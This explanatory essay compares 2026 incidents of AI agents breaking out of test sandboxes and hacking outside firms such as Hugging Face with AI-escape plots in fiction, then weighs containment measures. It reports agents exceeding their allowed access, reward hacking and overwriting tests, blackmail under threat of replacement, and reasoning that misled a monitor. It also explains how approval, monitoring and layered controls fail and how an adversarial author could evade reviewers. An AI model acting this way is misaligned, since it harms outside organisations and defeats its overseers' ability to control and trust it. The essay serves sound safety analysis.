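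OpenAI regained control within days of recognising the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that its agents were working towards independence. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on the test, which agrees with most of what the investigators found. Anthropic likewise found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond its exercises. So OpenAI temporarily lost control of agents that were still trying to do a version of the job it had given them. An AI's motive makes little difference to the company it harms, but it affects where a developer should expect trouble.

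All the disclosed break-ins at outside organisations that summer came from hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to behave like this in ordinary use. In a security update, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents attacking outsiders. These are reasons not to assume that every capable agent does this. But agents also run into obstacles in ordinary work, such as a missing file or a failed download, and the OpenAI agent that first attacked the package service was trying to fill in a spreadsheet.

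## How do escapes in fiction compare with the record?

AIs in novels usually have a personality, a long-term plan and something to lose. They seldom attack a computer because they cannot finish a routine task such as a spreadsheet. Still, a few writers worked out in practical detail how an AI might achieve its goals by writing code, sending letters or hiring people, and most did so before any AI could have tried it. Comparing their plots with the incidents of 2026 gives some idea of how much of the danger people could foresee just by thinking about it.

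### A blueprint, a password and an office full of typists

In David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), a company considers shutting down a self-aware computer called HARLIE because it costs too much. HARLIE's supervising psychologist, David Auberson, has to show that it can make a profit. Novotny (2019) recounts in *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold* how HARLIE connects to computers outside the company, reprograms them, and secretly corresponds with Stanley Kroft, the scientist whose invention made its mind possible. HARLIE also prints 180,000 feet of specifications for a new machine, the Graphic Omniscient Device (G.O.D.), which would give it access to all knowledge. Kroft turns out to be a major shareholder and bullies the board into accepting the plan. It emerges only afterward that the machine will mainly benefit HARLIE.

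HARLIE gains unauthorised outside access by reprogramming other people's computers, but survives because the board approves a plan that no director can have read. The plan is 180,000 feet long, or about 196,000 pages of ordinary 11-inch paper, and would take more than five years to read at 100 pages a day. Under Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box game, a gatekeeper who accepted a complicated blueprint would still have won. Gerrold had made that kind of acceptance the climax of his novel 30 years earlier.

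In Gerrold's later rewrite of the book, HARLIE also resorts to blackmail. Gauthier, in *Book Review*, reads Auberson's anger about this as a sign that the affection between him and HARLIE is fading.

William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) has stricter safeguards. The law limits how powerful an AI may become, and an agency called the Turing Registry enforces it. The AI Wintermute is half of a larger mind, and its makers gave it a need to join the other half. The two can join only if somebody speaks a password at a terminal in the villa of the family that owns them. Wintermute's design prevents it from knowing the password, so it hires people. It builds a new personality, "Armitage", on the ruined mind of a former army officer, and Armitage recruits a hacker called Case, a mercenary called Molly and several others. Case has a slow poison in his body that Armitage will neutralise only when the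 job is done. The crew discovers that it is working for Wintermute but carries on. Officers from the Turing Registry arrest Case, but Wintermute kills them.

Wintermute, the AI in William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, already acts all over the world, but it is restricted in what it can become. Lifting the restriction requires a person to say a word that Wintermute cannot know. This is a better safeguard than most in fiction, because hacking alone can't defeat it. It fails because Wintermute can pay some people and threaten others until one of its owners gives in. Gibson said the book has lasted because he knew almost nothing about the technology he was writing about, but this part of the plot depends very little on technology.

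In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011 to 2016), a surveillance system called the Machine predicts violent crimes for the American government. Its builder, Harold Finch, worried that it was attached to him like a child to a parent, so he made it erase its memory every midnight. MetaFilter's *Person of Interest* (2024) recaps a 2013 episode in which Finch investigates Ernest Thornhill, a businessman the Machine invented. Thornhill opened a bank account with a penny and turned it into $20 million, and his only photograph is a composite of three others. He owns a company whose clerks have never met him. The Machine prints its memory before each erasure, and the clerks type it back in the next day from pages that look like gibberish.

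In the following episode, Finch and others reach the site where the government keeps the Machine and find that it has moved itself elsewhere. This resembles self-exfiltration, though Finch had secretly given it the freedom to protect itself if it was in danger. The nightly erasure failed because it cleared the Machine's memory but not the paper in the clerks' trays. The notes that OpenAI's agents left in a shared package service had a similar effect, since later agents found and used them.

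### Company email and a rule against games

William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011) is set in an office much like those where people now use AI. ELOPe, an add-on for a company's email service, rewrites messages to make them more persuasive. It works even on members of its own project team who know that it has altered what they are reading. But it uses so much computing power that a manager threatens to remove it from the servers. According to Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014), the lead developer, David Ryan, responds by working through the night to let ELOPe read and silently change all the company's internal email to defend and advance the ELOPe project.

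The project soon has 5,000 servers meant for other divisions. People who look into it too closely lose access to their accounts. As Wayland (2012) recounts, ELOPe orders new software that lets it do more by email, and has remote-controlled weapons installed at an offshore data centre. Ryan tries to remove his overnight change but can't. Gene Keyes, an employee who distrusts computers, works out what is happening. He keeps paper records because "paper doesn't change", and ELOPe cannot edit his printouts.

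Employees in the novel fill in purchase orders and move servers because they get emails, apparently from colleagues, asking them to. Nobody has to be persuaded to release an AI. Fourmilab points out that ELOPe would pursue its goal just as effectively whether or not it was conscious. Howitt (2019) reviewed the novel in *Cyber Canon Book Review*, published by the security company Palo Alto Networks. He did not think it belonged in a hall of fame for cybersecurity books, but wrote that it "gets the cybersecurity details right".

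The physicist Max Tegmark opened his non-fiction book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about the Omega Team, a group inside a large company that secretly builds a superhuman AI called Prometheus and is very afraid that it will break out. In the version published in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), Prometheus first earns money by doing small online jobs, such as transcribing recordings. The team doesn't trust code from Prometheus, so it runs the software for this work in a box that lets in one audio file, lets out one text document and then erases its memory. This applies the principle of least privilege about as strictly as possible.

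The team also refuses to let Prometheus make computer games for sale, although it expects they would earn a fortune within days. A game would run on the players' own machines, where the team couldn't confine it, and it might carry a means for Prometheus to break out. The team has Prometheus make animated films instead. Films can still change what people think, and the team comes to rely on that. In *Prometheus Wired*, Impett lists the later steps. Prometheus produces research reports, which the team passes to human researchers a little at a time, and then manipulates elections through online media until the company runs a world government.

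Prometheus doesn't escape in this opening version, which is about people who use a confined AI to take power. The study guide SuperSummary says that Tegmark retells the story later in the book and makes it more sinister. In one retelling, Prometheus escapes by winning over a team member whose wife has died.

The Omegas ban games because they won't let outsiders run code that Prometheus has written. But companies now buy AI-written code from AI developers, and Anthropic has Claude write most of its new production code. Tegmark's characters had reason to be stricter, since they were dealing with a superhuman AI, but their ban would cover even the cottage firm's cancellation rule.

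### The stories beside the record

| Case | What people trusted the AI with | What it wanted | Who helped | Which restriction failed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When HARLIE Was One* | A plan to make the company money | To stay switched on | Kroft, then the board | The limits of the company's own network, and the board's judgement | Auberson, apparently because HARLIE let him |
| *Neuromancer* | Its owners' business | To join its other half | Hired criminals, some under threat | A legal limit and a password that only people could know | The Turing Registry, whose officers it killed |
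| *Person of Interest* | Surveillance data and crime prediction | To keep its memory | Clerks who had never met their employer | Nightly erasure | Finch and a rival hacker, Root |
| *Avogadro Corp* | Reading and rewriting company email | To protect and advance its own project, as a developer had specified | Employees who obeyed altered emails | The manager's control over servers | Keyes, from paper records |
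| *Life 3.0*, opening tale | Films, research and small online jobs, but no games | What the team told it to want | Researchers who did not know where the reports came from | None, because the box held | Nobody outside the team |
| Mythos Preview test (2026) | A sandboxed computer | To do what the simulated user had asked, and show that it had | Nobody | Limits on network access | The researcher it emailed, as instructed |
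| Hugging Face incident (2026) | Hacking exercises in sandboxes | A good test score | Other agents | Isolation from the internet and from one another | OpenAI staff, in part, from May, and Hugging Face in July |

Two well-known films differ from all of these. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the computer doesn't need indirect control because the American government gives it direct control of nuclear weapons from the start, and it uses them to blackmail world leaders. According to HiLobrow's *KLAATU YOU (41)* (2020), the scientists treat each early warning as a sign of how well the machine is working, and end by advising everyone to obey.

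*Ex Machina* (2014) is closer to the AI-box game. Ava, a robot in a remote house, persuades a young programmer to help her leave. Her maker then reveals that he was testing whether she could use the visitor to get out. Like the Mythos Preview test, his test shows whether the AI is able to escape. But he had also given Ava a strong reason to leave, because he meant to replace her. She locks her helper in when she goes. Most gatekeepers have several colleagues who could stop an escape, but the programmer has only Ava's maker, who watches the two of them on camera and works out too late what the programmer has done.

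### What the writers foresaw

In the record, as in fiction, helpers need not know whom they are helping. Thornhill's clerks think they have an ordinary job, and Avogadro's employees think they are following their managers' instructions. In 2026, security companies' systems ran a harmful package without anyone there knowing that Claude had published it. An agent in the British government's tests invented several people to pressure a software maintainer, much as the Machine invented Thornhill. However, the maintainer refused, and the systems that ran the package belonged to companies whose business is to inspect suspicious software. So far, unwitting human helpers have played a smaller part in the record than in fiction.

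Hertling's fiction and *Person of Interest* also correctly showed that an AI could act through routine business systems such as email, purchasing and data entry. These systems turn messages into actions without anyone having to think hard about them, and they work because people trust them. The package service at OpenAI was the same kind of system, and agents could reach it because they needed it for their work.

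Fiction is a less reliable guide to detection. In the novels, somebody notices an oddity, follows it up and exposes the danger. Keyes does this alone in an empty building over a two-week holiday. The 2026 record has no single moment of discovery. Between May and July, several people at OpenAI each noticed part of the problem without seeing how the parts fitted together, which is a familiar way for a large organisation to fail.

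### One mind or many agents?

HARLIE, Wintermute and the Machine are each a single character with a goal that lasts the whole story. The break-in at Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, most running on the same model, and each was working toward a good score on a task that would be over in days. Wintermute could be patient because it always needed to join its other half, but an agent's reason to target Hugging Face ended with its task.

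The fictional AIs are also much better at planning. HARLIE predicts how a boardroom will behave, and Wintermute recruits a crew in several cities for a job that takes one afternoon. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, attacked another company to learn about a check that OpenAI was not using. Stephen Hawking said the real risk with AI "isn't malice but competence". The agents had little malice and were very good at breaking into computers, but they were poor at judging whether it would help them.

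Bostrom attributes the novelists' choice to what he calls a "good story bias". People overrate scenarios that make a good plot, and a plot needs a character whose aims a reader can follow. Hundreds of near-identical agents trying to guess how a test works would be hard to make into a novel. Hertling came closest to that in his sequel, *AI Apocalypse* (2012), in which a teenager writes a computer virus that evolves into many competing AIs. They learn to trade with one another and then with people. Wayland describes these AIs as aggressive and quick to see humans as a threat, so they still have the motives of characters.

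*Avogadro Corp* is the partial exception on motive. ELOPe protects itself because Ryan, a tired developer facing a deadline, gave it the goal of advancing its own project. It has no childhood, resentment or love of liberty. That is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic found when they examined their own training, where pursuing a goal that people had set led to behaviour nobody had asked for. But Ryan told ELOPe to defend the project, whereas nobody at OpenAI had told its agents to get online.

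The endings also differ. ELOPe spreads beyond its company's servers, and the Machine moves to a place its owners cannot find. In the two real cases, no weights are known to have moved, and the developers could stop any agent they knew about. Of the four events that people call escape, the novels tend to end in self-exfiltration or autonomous replication, while the real cases went no further than unauthorised outside access.

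This comparison is itself biased, because the record contains only what somebody noticed, and an AI that schemed as well as HARLIE might not appear in it. The agents of 2026 were also far less capable than the AIs in these books. Their behaviour is a good reason to doubt that present systems have a lasting wish for freedom, but we can't conclude from it what a much more capable system would want.

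### Sable, an argument in the form of a story

The most debated recent escape story appears in a work of non-fiction, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares. A company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on an enormous number of processors for less than a day to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable comes to see the company's control as an obstacle and conceals this. It later copies itself to outside computers and acquires money and human helpers, and humanity eventually dies out. Yudkowsky and Soares say they invented the details and are predicting only the ending, much as someone who cannot predict a strong chess program's moves can still predict that it will beat an amateur.

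The argument behind the story doesn't depend on Sable's particular moves. If Anyone Builds It, the book's companion website, imagines an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, who is supposed to build new technology by following its instructions, including many steps she doesn't fully understand. The site argues that the AI can then act in the physical world through her. This could work even if Alice isn't gullible, and the directors who approve HARLIE's machine and the researchers who receive Prometheus's reports aren't gullible either. The argument is persuasive when the work goes beyond what Alice can check, but much weaker for something like a transcript, which she can compare with the recording.

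Critics have focused on how quickly the AI's abilities grow in the story. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten in September 2025, largely shared its concern but found the scenario needlessly dramatic, partly because it relies on a sudden technical advance. Clara Collier objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that the book depends on a rapid leap in ability without properly defending the idea. If AI improves in smaller steps, people can study weaker systems and correct the mistakes they make with them before such mistakes become fatal.

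The incidents of 2026 partly support Collier, because the agents misbehaved in ways that people could detect, nobody died, and developers changed their training and their sandboxes afterwards. The incidents also give some support to Yudkowsky and Soares, because a warning from a weaker system helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had seen agents online without permission about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

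### Do stories about AI change how models behave?

A model's training text is likely to include novels, plot summaries and years of forum arguments about how an AI might escape. Developers then train the model to act as an AI assistant. If its behavior in that role is shaped by the descriptions of AIs in its training text, then both stories about scheming AIs and essays warning against them could help produce such AIs.

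Experiments show that training a model on descriptions of AI misbehaviour can change how it behaves. For *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no examples for it to copy. The model flattered users more often and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that scored its code. Ordinary later training removed the most serious misbehaviour.

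Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models from the beginning on text with varying amounts of discussion about AI. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned behaviour on the researchers' tests from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them.

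Anthropic has tried to use this effect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, from May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues reported that training older Claude models on stories about AIs behaving well improved their conduct in situations very different from the stories. Training on documents explaining Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. But some of the best results came from training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas, which reduced its misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. That training taught the model to reason about what someone should do, so text other than stories about AI can also affect how a model behaves.

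These results don't establish that science fiction caused the misbehaviour, because good stories might correct a fault that had another cause. The experiments also used large numbers of documents written for the purpose, so they don't show how much *Neuromancer* contributes to the behaviour of a model trained on a sizeable part of the internet.

Training on tasks that reward cheating explains the break-ins of 2026 better than fiction does. In Anthropic's experiment, a model became much more likely to break out of simulated sandboxes after such training. The novels in its training data were the same before and after, so they can't account for the change. Fiction might still influence what a model does once it has learned to cheat, but then one would expect more of the agents to have written about survival or freedom, and they wrote mostly about how the scorer worked.

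Blackmail is a more plausible example of fiction's influence, though the evidence is mixed even here. Anthropic's test presented Claude Opus 4 with the threat of replacement and emails revealing an affair, a situation much like the plot of a story, and the model responded with blackmail. But it did so far more often when it said the situation was real than when it said the situation was invented. A model's statements about its situation are an imperfect guide to what it has concluded, but this difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was only playing a part in a familiar story.

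## Which restrictions would close these routes, and at what cost?

Developers can also make limits harder to cross, whatever makes a model inclined to cross them. Restrictions range from sealing the AI off completely to giving it free use of its tools and relying on its training. The table applies six of them to the cottage firm's assistant, one at a time, though a real firm would combine several.

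| Restriction | What the assistant may do | What this stops | What it leaves open | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | Run on a sealed machine whose output nobody reads | Every route out, as long as the seal holds | Nothing, until somebody opens the seal | All the work |
| Oracle with narrow answers | Answer yes or no, or pick from a list | Escape through code or letters | Bad advice that the owner follows | The programming and the correspondence |
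| Least privilege, with outgoing connections refused by default | Write code and letters, and reach only the systems on a short list | Direct access to the internet, the bank and other guests' records | Faults in the listed systems, and harmful work that the firm accepts | Time, because somebody must approve each new connection |
| Human approval of each letter and software release | Write anything, but send and install nothing itself | Harm that the reviewer recognises | Harm that the reviewer overlooks | Quick replies, and many hours of an employee's time |
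| Monitoring with the power to stop | Send and install its own work while a monitor watches | Recognisably dangerous actions, if the monitor is fast enough | Harm that looks like ordinary work | Computing power, and good work that false alarms interrupt |
| Training alone | Use all its tools freely | Actions it has learned to avoid | Situations that its training did not cover | Very little from day to day |

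### Isolation and narrow answers

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that perfect isolation, such as burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, is easy but pointless. A developer can also cut an AI off from the internet and still read its results, which is enough for some jobs. In a hacking test, for example, the developer wants a score and a record of what the model did, without any effect on the outside world. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had really lacked an internet connection. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block every outside connection by default except the one to the model, and to verify this before every test.

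Isolation can also cause problems, as it did when OpenAI's agent could not get the files for its spreadsheet. Anthropic therefore asks testers to confirm that a model can solve each exercise using only what is inside the sandbox. Sealing a sandbox without checking this may give the agent a reason to look for gaps in it.

An oracle is less restricted, because people read its answers. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. People act on what an oracle tells them, so one with its own aims could choose its answers to influence them.

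Narrower answers leave less room for this. A yes-or-no answer carries one of two possible messages, and 20 of them carry one of 2²⁰, or about a million. Even a short program would take thousands of such answers, so the oracle could hardly pass code to the firm. But if the owner asks whether it would be safe to connect the AI to the payment accounts, a single false "yes" could do more harm than a page of bad code.

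Researchers later designed an oracle that would have no motive to steer its readers. On randomly chosen occasions, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone and later compares it with what happened. The oracle earns a score only on those occasions. If it cares only about that score, it gains nothing by influencing people, because nobody reads the scored answers. This would work for a forecast of how many cottages people will book in August, but not for a letter to a guest, which is only useful if somebody reads it. The design also assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the scoring, but many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were looking for a way to reach the scorer.

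Bostrom also suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when they all agree. This helps against an error that only one of them makes. But oracles with the same training may share an error, and then their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

### What can the AI reach?

The cottage firm wants code and letters, so an oracle is of limited use to it. The firm can instead let the AI produce both and restrict what the AI can reach while working. If outgoing connections are blocked by default, a program can contact only approved destinations. Anthropic has set up its computing clusters this way.

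OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection in July either. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that this was not enough, because the agents could reach shared services with wider access than their own. Lampson had anticipated this problem in 1973 with his rule that anything a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. OpenAI now blocks both direct and indirect internet access for its riskiest work, except through a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web pages. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach.

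These rules need constant upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. If the cottage firm wants its letters to include tide times, an employee has to find a reliable source and add it to the list. A busy employee may instead approve a whole category of websites at once, which makes the list less protective than it appears.

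Companies have a strong commercial reason to widen access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the company would have refused a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but by May 2026 such access was routine and had made its developers more productive. Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and says that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood. Least privilege limits the damage, so a company that widens access relies more heavily on its estimate of the likelihood. That estimate is hard to check for rare behaviour, as the 24-hour test of Mythos Preview showed.

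### What happens when people approve everything?

Somebody or something still has to judge the letters and programs that the firm accepts. The obvious choice is a person who approves every action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally worked this way, asking the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that this prevents users from starting a large task and walking away.

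Frequent requests also cause *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read more critically when decisions are larger and less frequent.

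Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once per session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. A program that automatically judges each action before it runs blocked 89% of the same commands.

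Anthropic published these results while explaining why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so an engineer handling real customers' data might be more careful. But an engineer who caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate would still miss more than half of them.

Some users turn off permission requests because the interruptions bother them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point either bypassed them or let the program run commands without approval. A strict restriction can therefore protect less than a milder one if users find it tiresome enough to turn off.

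Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the automatic check handle all his own coding but approves actions by hand when the work affects other teams. The cottage firm could similarly have its engineer read the few software releases the AI produces each week, and have an employee read any letter that offers money or tells a guest where to go. An automatic check could handle the rest, such as replies about whether a cottage has a dishwasher.

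### How much harm gets through?

A simple estimate shows how much depends on the quality of review. Suppose an AI produces *N* outputs, a share *p* of them are harmful, and reviewers detect a share *c* of the harmful ones. The expected number of harmful outputs they miss is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose the cottage firm's AI writes 10,000 letters a year and one in 1,000 would do some harm, which makes 10 harmful letters. If the firm's reader catches 13.6% of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, between eight and nine go out. If an automatic check catches 89%, about one does. Both rates are for catching dangerous commands, and letters may be easier or harder to judge. The number of harmful letters that go out also grows with volume, so a firm that wrote ten times as many letters would need to catch about 99% of the harmful ones to let only about one through.

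This calculation works for honest mistakes but fails if the author can choose the kinds of harm that reviewers tend to miss. The detection rate is an average over different kinds of harm. Suppose the firm's reader catches 99% of letters that quote a wrong price but only 10% of letters that send a family to the wrong place, and nine in ten harmful letters are of the first kind. The average detection rate is then about 90%, and one of the 10 harmful letters gets through. An author that wanted to do harm and knew the reader's habits could write only letters of the second kind. Nine of the 10 would then get through, even though the reader is working as well as before.

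Against such an author, the firm should look at the lowest detection rate for any serious kind of harm and ignore the average. A good record doesn't prove the author safe either, because the author also controls *p* and can behave well until something important is at stake. Developers can measure the detection rate more realistically by having people try to defeat the check. When the safety company Apollo Research did this for Claude Code, Anthropic used the results to improve the check, whose miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

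### Monitoring that can stop the work

A monitor can watch an AI continuously, including when no employee is awake to approve its actions. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The company says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

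An alert is only useful if somebody acts on it, and in June OpenAI staff investigated one but let the test continue. Under the new rule, people who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an agent might still have about an hour before anyone stopped it, which is a long time for software that works without pause. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

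Anthropic now runs a check on its hacking tests. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar check in Claude Code has stopped Claude from overstepping in smaller ways while working for Anthropic's own staff. In one case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and the check stopped Claude from assigning a role with full administrative control.

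OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though this varies widely between tasks. False alarms also interrupt ordinary work. At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action. This figure doesn't separate real dangers from false alarms, though Anthropic presents it as a sign that the blocking is useful.

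Monitors can also miss serious cases. Anthropic found that its live check reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents, but that one of its slower monitors would have missed the worst of them because the model's stated reasoning misled it. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. The cottage firm's monitor could detect an attempt to connect to a bank, but it would have no way to check whether the neighbour really has the keys.

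### Training the AI to stop

Training is meant to make an AI less likely to start doing something it shouldn't, while isolation, approval and monitoring are meant to stop it once it has started. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its use of training scores that depend on how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These scores reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification, or stopping safely. An agent with an impossible task can then lose reward by trying a forbidden route. OpenAI is also training its models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

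Anthropic had begun repairing its training tasks before July. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged problems, such as loopholes and broken instructions, in more than 10% of those in use. The repair also depended on the judgement of human reviewers, who in some cases had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and so kept faulty tasks in use for longer.

Later Claude models behaved better in a simulation of the incident in which Mythos 5 published a harmful package. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure because the newer models acted only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. But if a model really did take such an action in 30% of these situations, and each occasion were independent, it would have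 about a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten occasions. Training can make escape attempts much rarer, but still not rare enough for a developer to remove the other restrictions.

A model trained to stop more readily will also abandon some difficult tasks it could have finished properly. OpenAI calls persistence crucial for complex problems, and customers pay for it. Training has to teach the model to tell a hard task from an impossible one, which people often can't do either.

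Instructions can change a model's behaviour without further training. The instructions and software of OpenAI's ordinary products could reduce a model's inclination to compromise outside systems more than 100-fold. This finding is preliminary, and the reduction may be smaller in other conditions, but it suggests that the July agents were far more dangerous than the same models would have been in ordinary use.

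Even a hundredfold reduction leaves a problem when there are many agents. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A hundredth of that is seven, which might still have been enough, because one agent found the credentials that others then used. OpenAI will also sometimes need to test its models without the usual protections. For such tests, Anthropic recommends an easier precaution, telling the model explicitly which systems it may touch. It suggests writing "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence can turn out to be false.

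### Why several controls can fail together

OpenAI's main security lesson from the incident is that a developer needs several overlapping, independent controls for each purpose. It wrote in its report that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". Anthropic reached a similar view after admitting that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment.

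Whether controls fail independently matters as much as how many there are. If three barriers each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If the same fault defeats all of them, they fail together one time in ten, so the second and third barriers add no protection.

Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers gives an idea of how hard independence is to achieve. The automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Using both would have blocked 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Six is a small number, but it suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognise.

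OpenAI has tried to make the layers of protection in its new systems independent, so that a breach of one stays contained. It now requires its riskiest code to run in stronger sandboxes, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and a separate set for the wider group of computers. It assumes that a model may attack these controls. It has also started using its own models to test the barriers regularly, because engineers constantly change large systems and can accidentally open a gap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a plan that combines sandboxing, monitoring, blocking safeguards and alignment from a model's training to its public release.

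These changes were disruptive. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and in August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It also quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the attack. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training for several weeks and also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. As part of a security effort begun in April, it had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had stopped work on most new features. Both companies could absorb the disruption, but a smaller competitor might find that much harder.

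### Is layered security enough?

By the end of September 2026, people who usually stay out of AI safety had joined the argument. Green (2026), a cryptographer who tries hard not to work on AI, set out to referee it in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*

The incidents give some support to the view that enough well-built layers of computer security will prevent escape. An open connection made Anthropic's incidents possible, and Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox. A monitored agent that has to defeat several independent barriers will usually fail at one of them. But OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws, so keeping the software up to date would not have been enough. Layers are also much better at restricting what an AI can reach than what it can put in a letter. They are probably enough for the cottage firm, whose AI has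 little to gain by escaping.

Others hold that containment mainly buys time for alignment, as Chalmers and Bostrom did before such agents existed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that security alone is enough. Anthropic says that secure infrastructure will always be only one of several necessary layers, and that Claude should behave well when the others fail. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If that happens, it will be hard to describe security as an alternative to alignment, because the defending models will need to be trustworthy too, and a flaw in the training they share with the models they watch could weaken several layers at once.

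Extra time helps only if alignment improves faster than the models become more dangerous. Anthropic says that alignment and security must both mature faster than capabilities advance, and it supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders could verify. No company can arrange such a slowdown alone, and it would probably require laws.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They argue on their website that developers won't keep such an AI confined, because an AI with access to email and the web earns more money, and a cautious company would lose to a reckless one. Anthropic's account of how quickly it came to treat wide access as routine supports this prediction. The pauses after July are some evidence against it, since two leading developers accepted delays to restrict their models. But those pauses followed real break-ins,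 and most of the restricted work was due to resume.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, using the example of Alice, that confinement would fail even if developers tried it. The other restrictions do offer little protection against an invention that no human understands. Isolation would mean giving up the invention, a reviewer could not judge it, and a monitor could not identify its dangerous parts. Unless somebody could specify what the invention must never do, in terms precise enough for a machine to check a proof, most of the safety would have to come from the AI's own aims. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that alignment could work in principle, so their disagreement with the companies is largely about whether anyone can achieve it before building an AI that the other restrictions could not contain.

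## Who can make the restrictions hold?

Developers knew about most of these restrictions before July 2026 but had not applied them everywhere. OpenAI already had monitors, for example, but did not run them on the test that went wrong. Thorough isolation is also inconvenient. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that engineers used to working through the cloud might have to fly to a data centre and plug into the network there (Gold, 2026, *What went wrong*). According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI said that even tightening the security of its existing test environment would slow its research.

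Some industries accept the drawbacks of such restrictions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, where operators often physically disconnect equipment from the internet. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Khlaaf's view that nuclear plants and big technology companies have very different safety standards. A nuclear operator needs a regulator's permission to run a plant, but Booth reported that no law governed the security of AI models that companies use internally.

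### Why a company might leave a restriction out

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CNN that developers have "a strong incentive" to go without security controls unless their competitors have them too. If one developer stopped its agents from reading email or running code, the cottage firm could buy an agent that did both from another developer.

Developers give AI agents wide access inside their own companies. In May 2026 METR published a study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the agents often had permissions comparable to an employee's, and METR knew of no company that strictly required people to oversee the agents' work. This suggests that few developers would tighten access voluntarily if that slowed them down. It doesn't prove that competition is the reason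 for the wide access, since a company with no rivals would also want its engineers to work faster.

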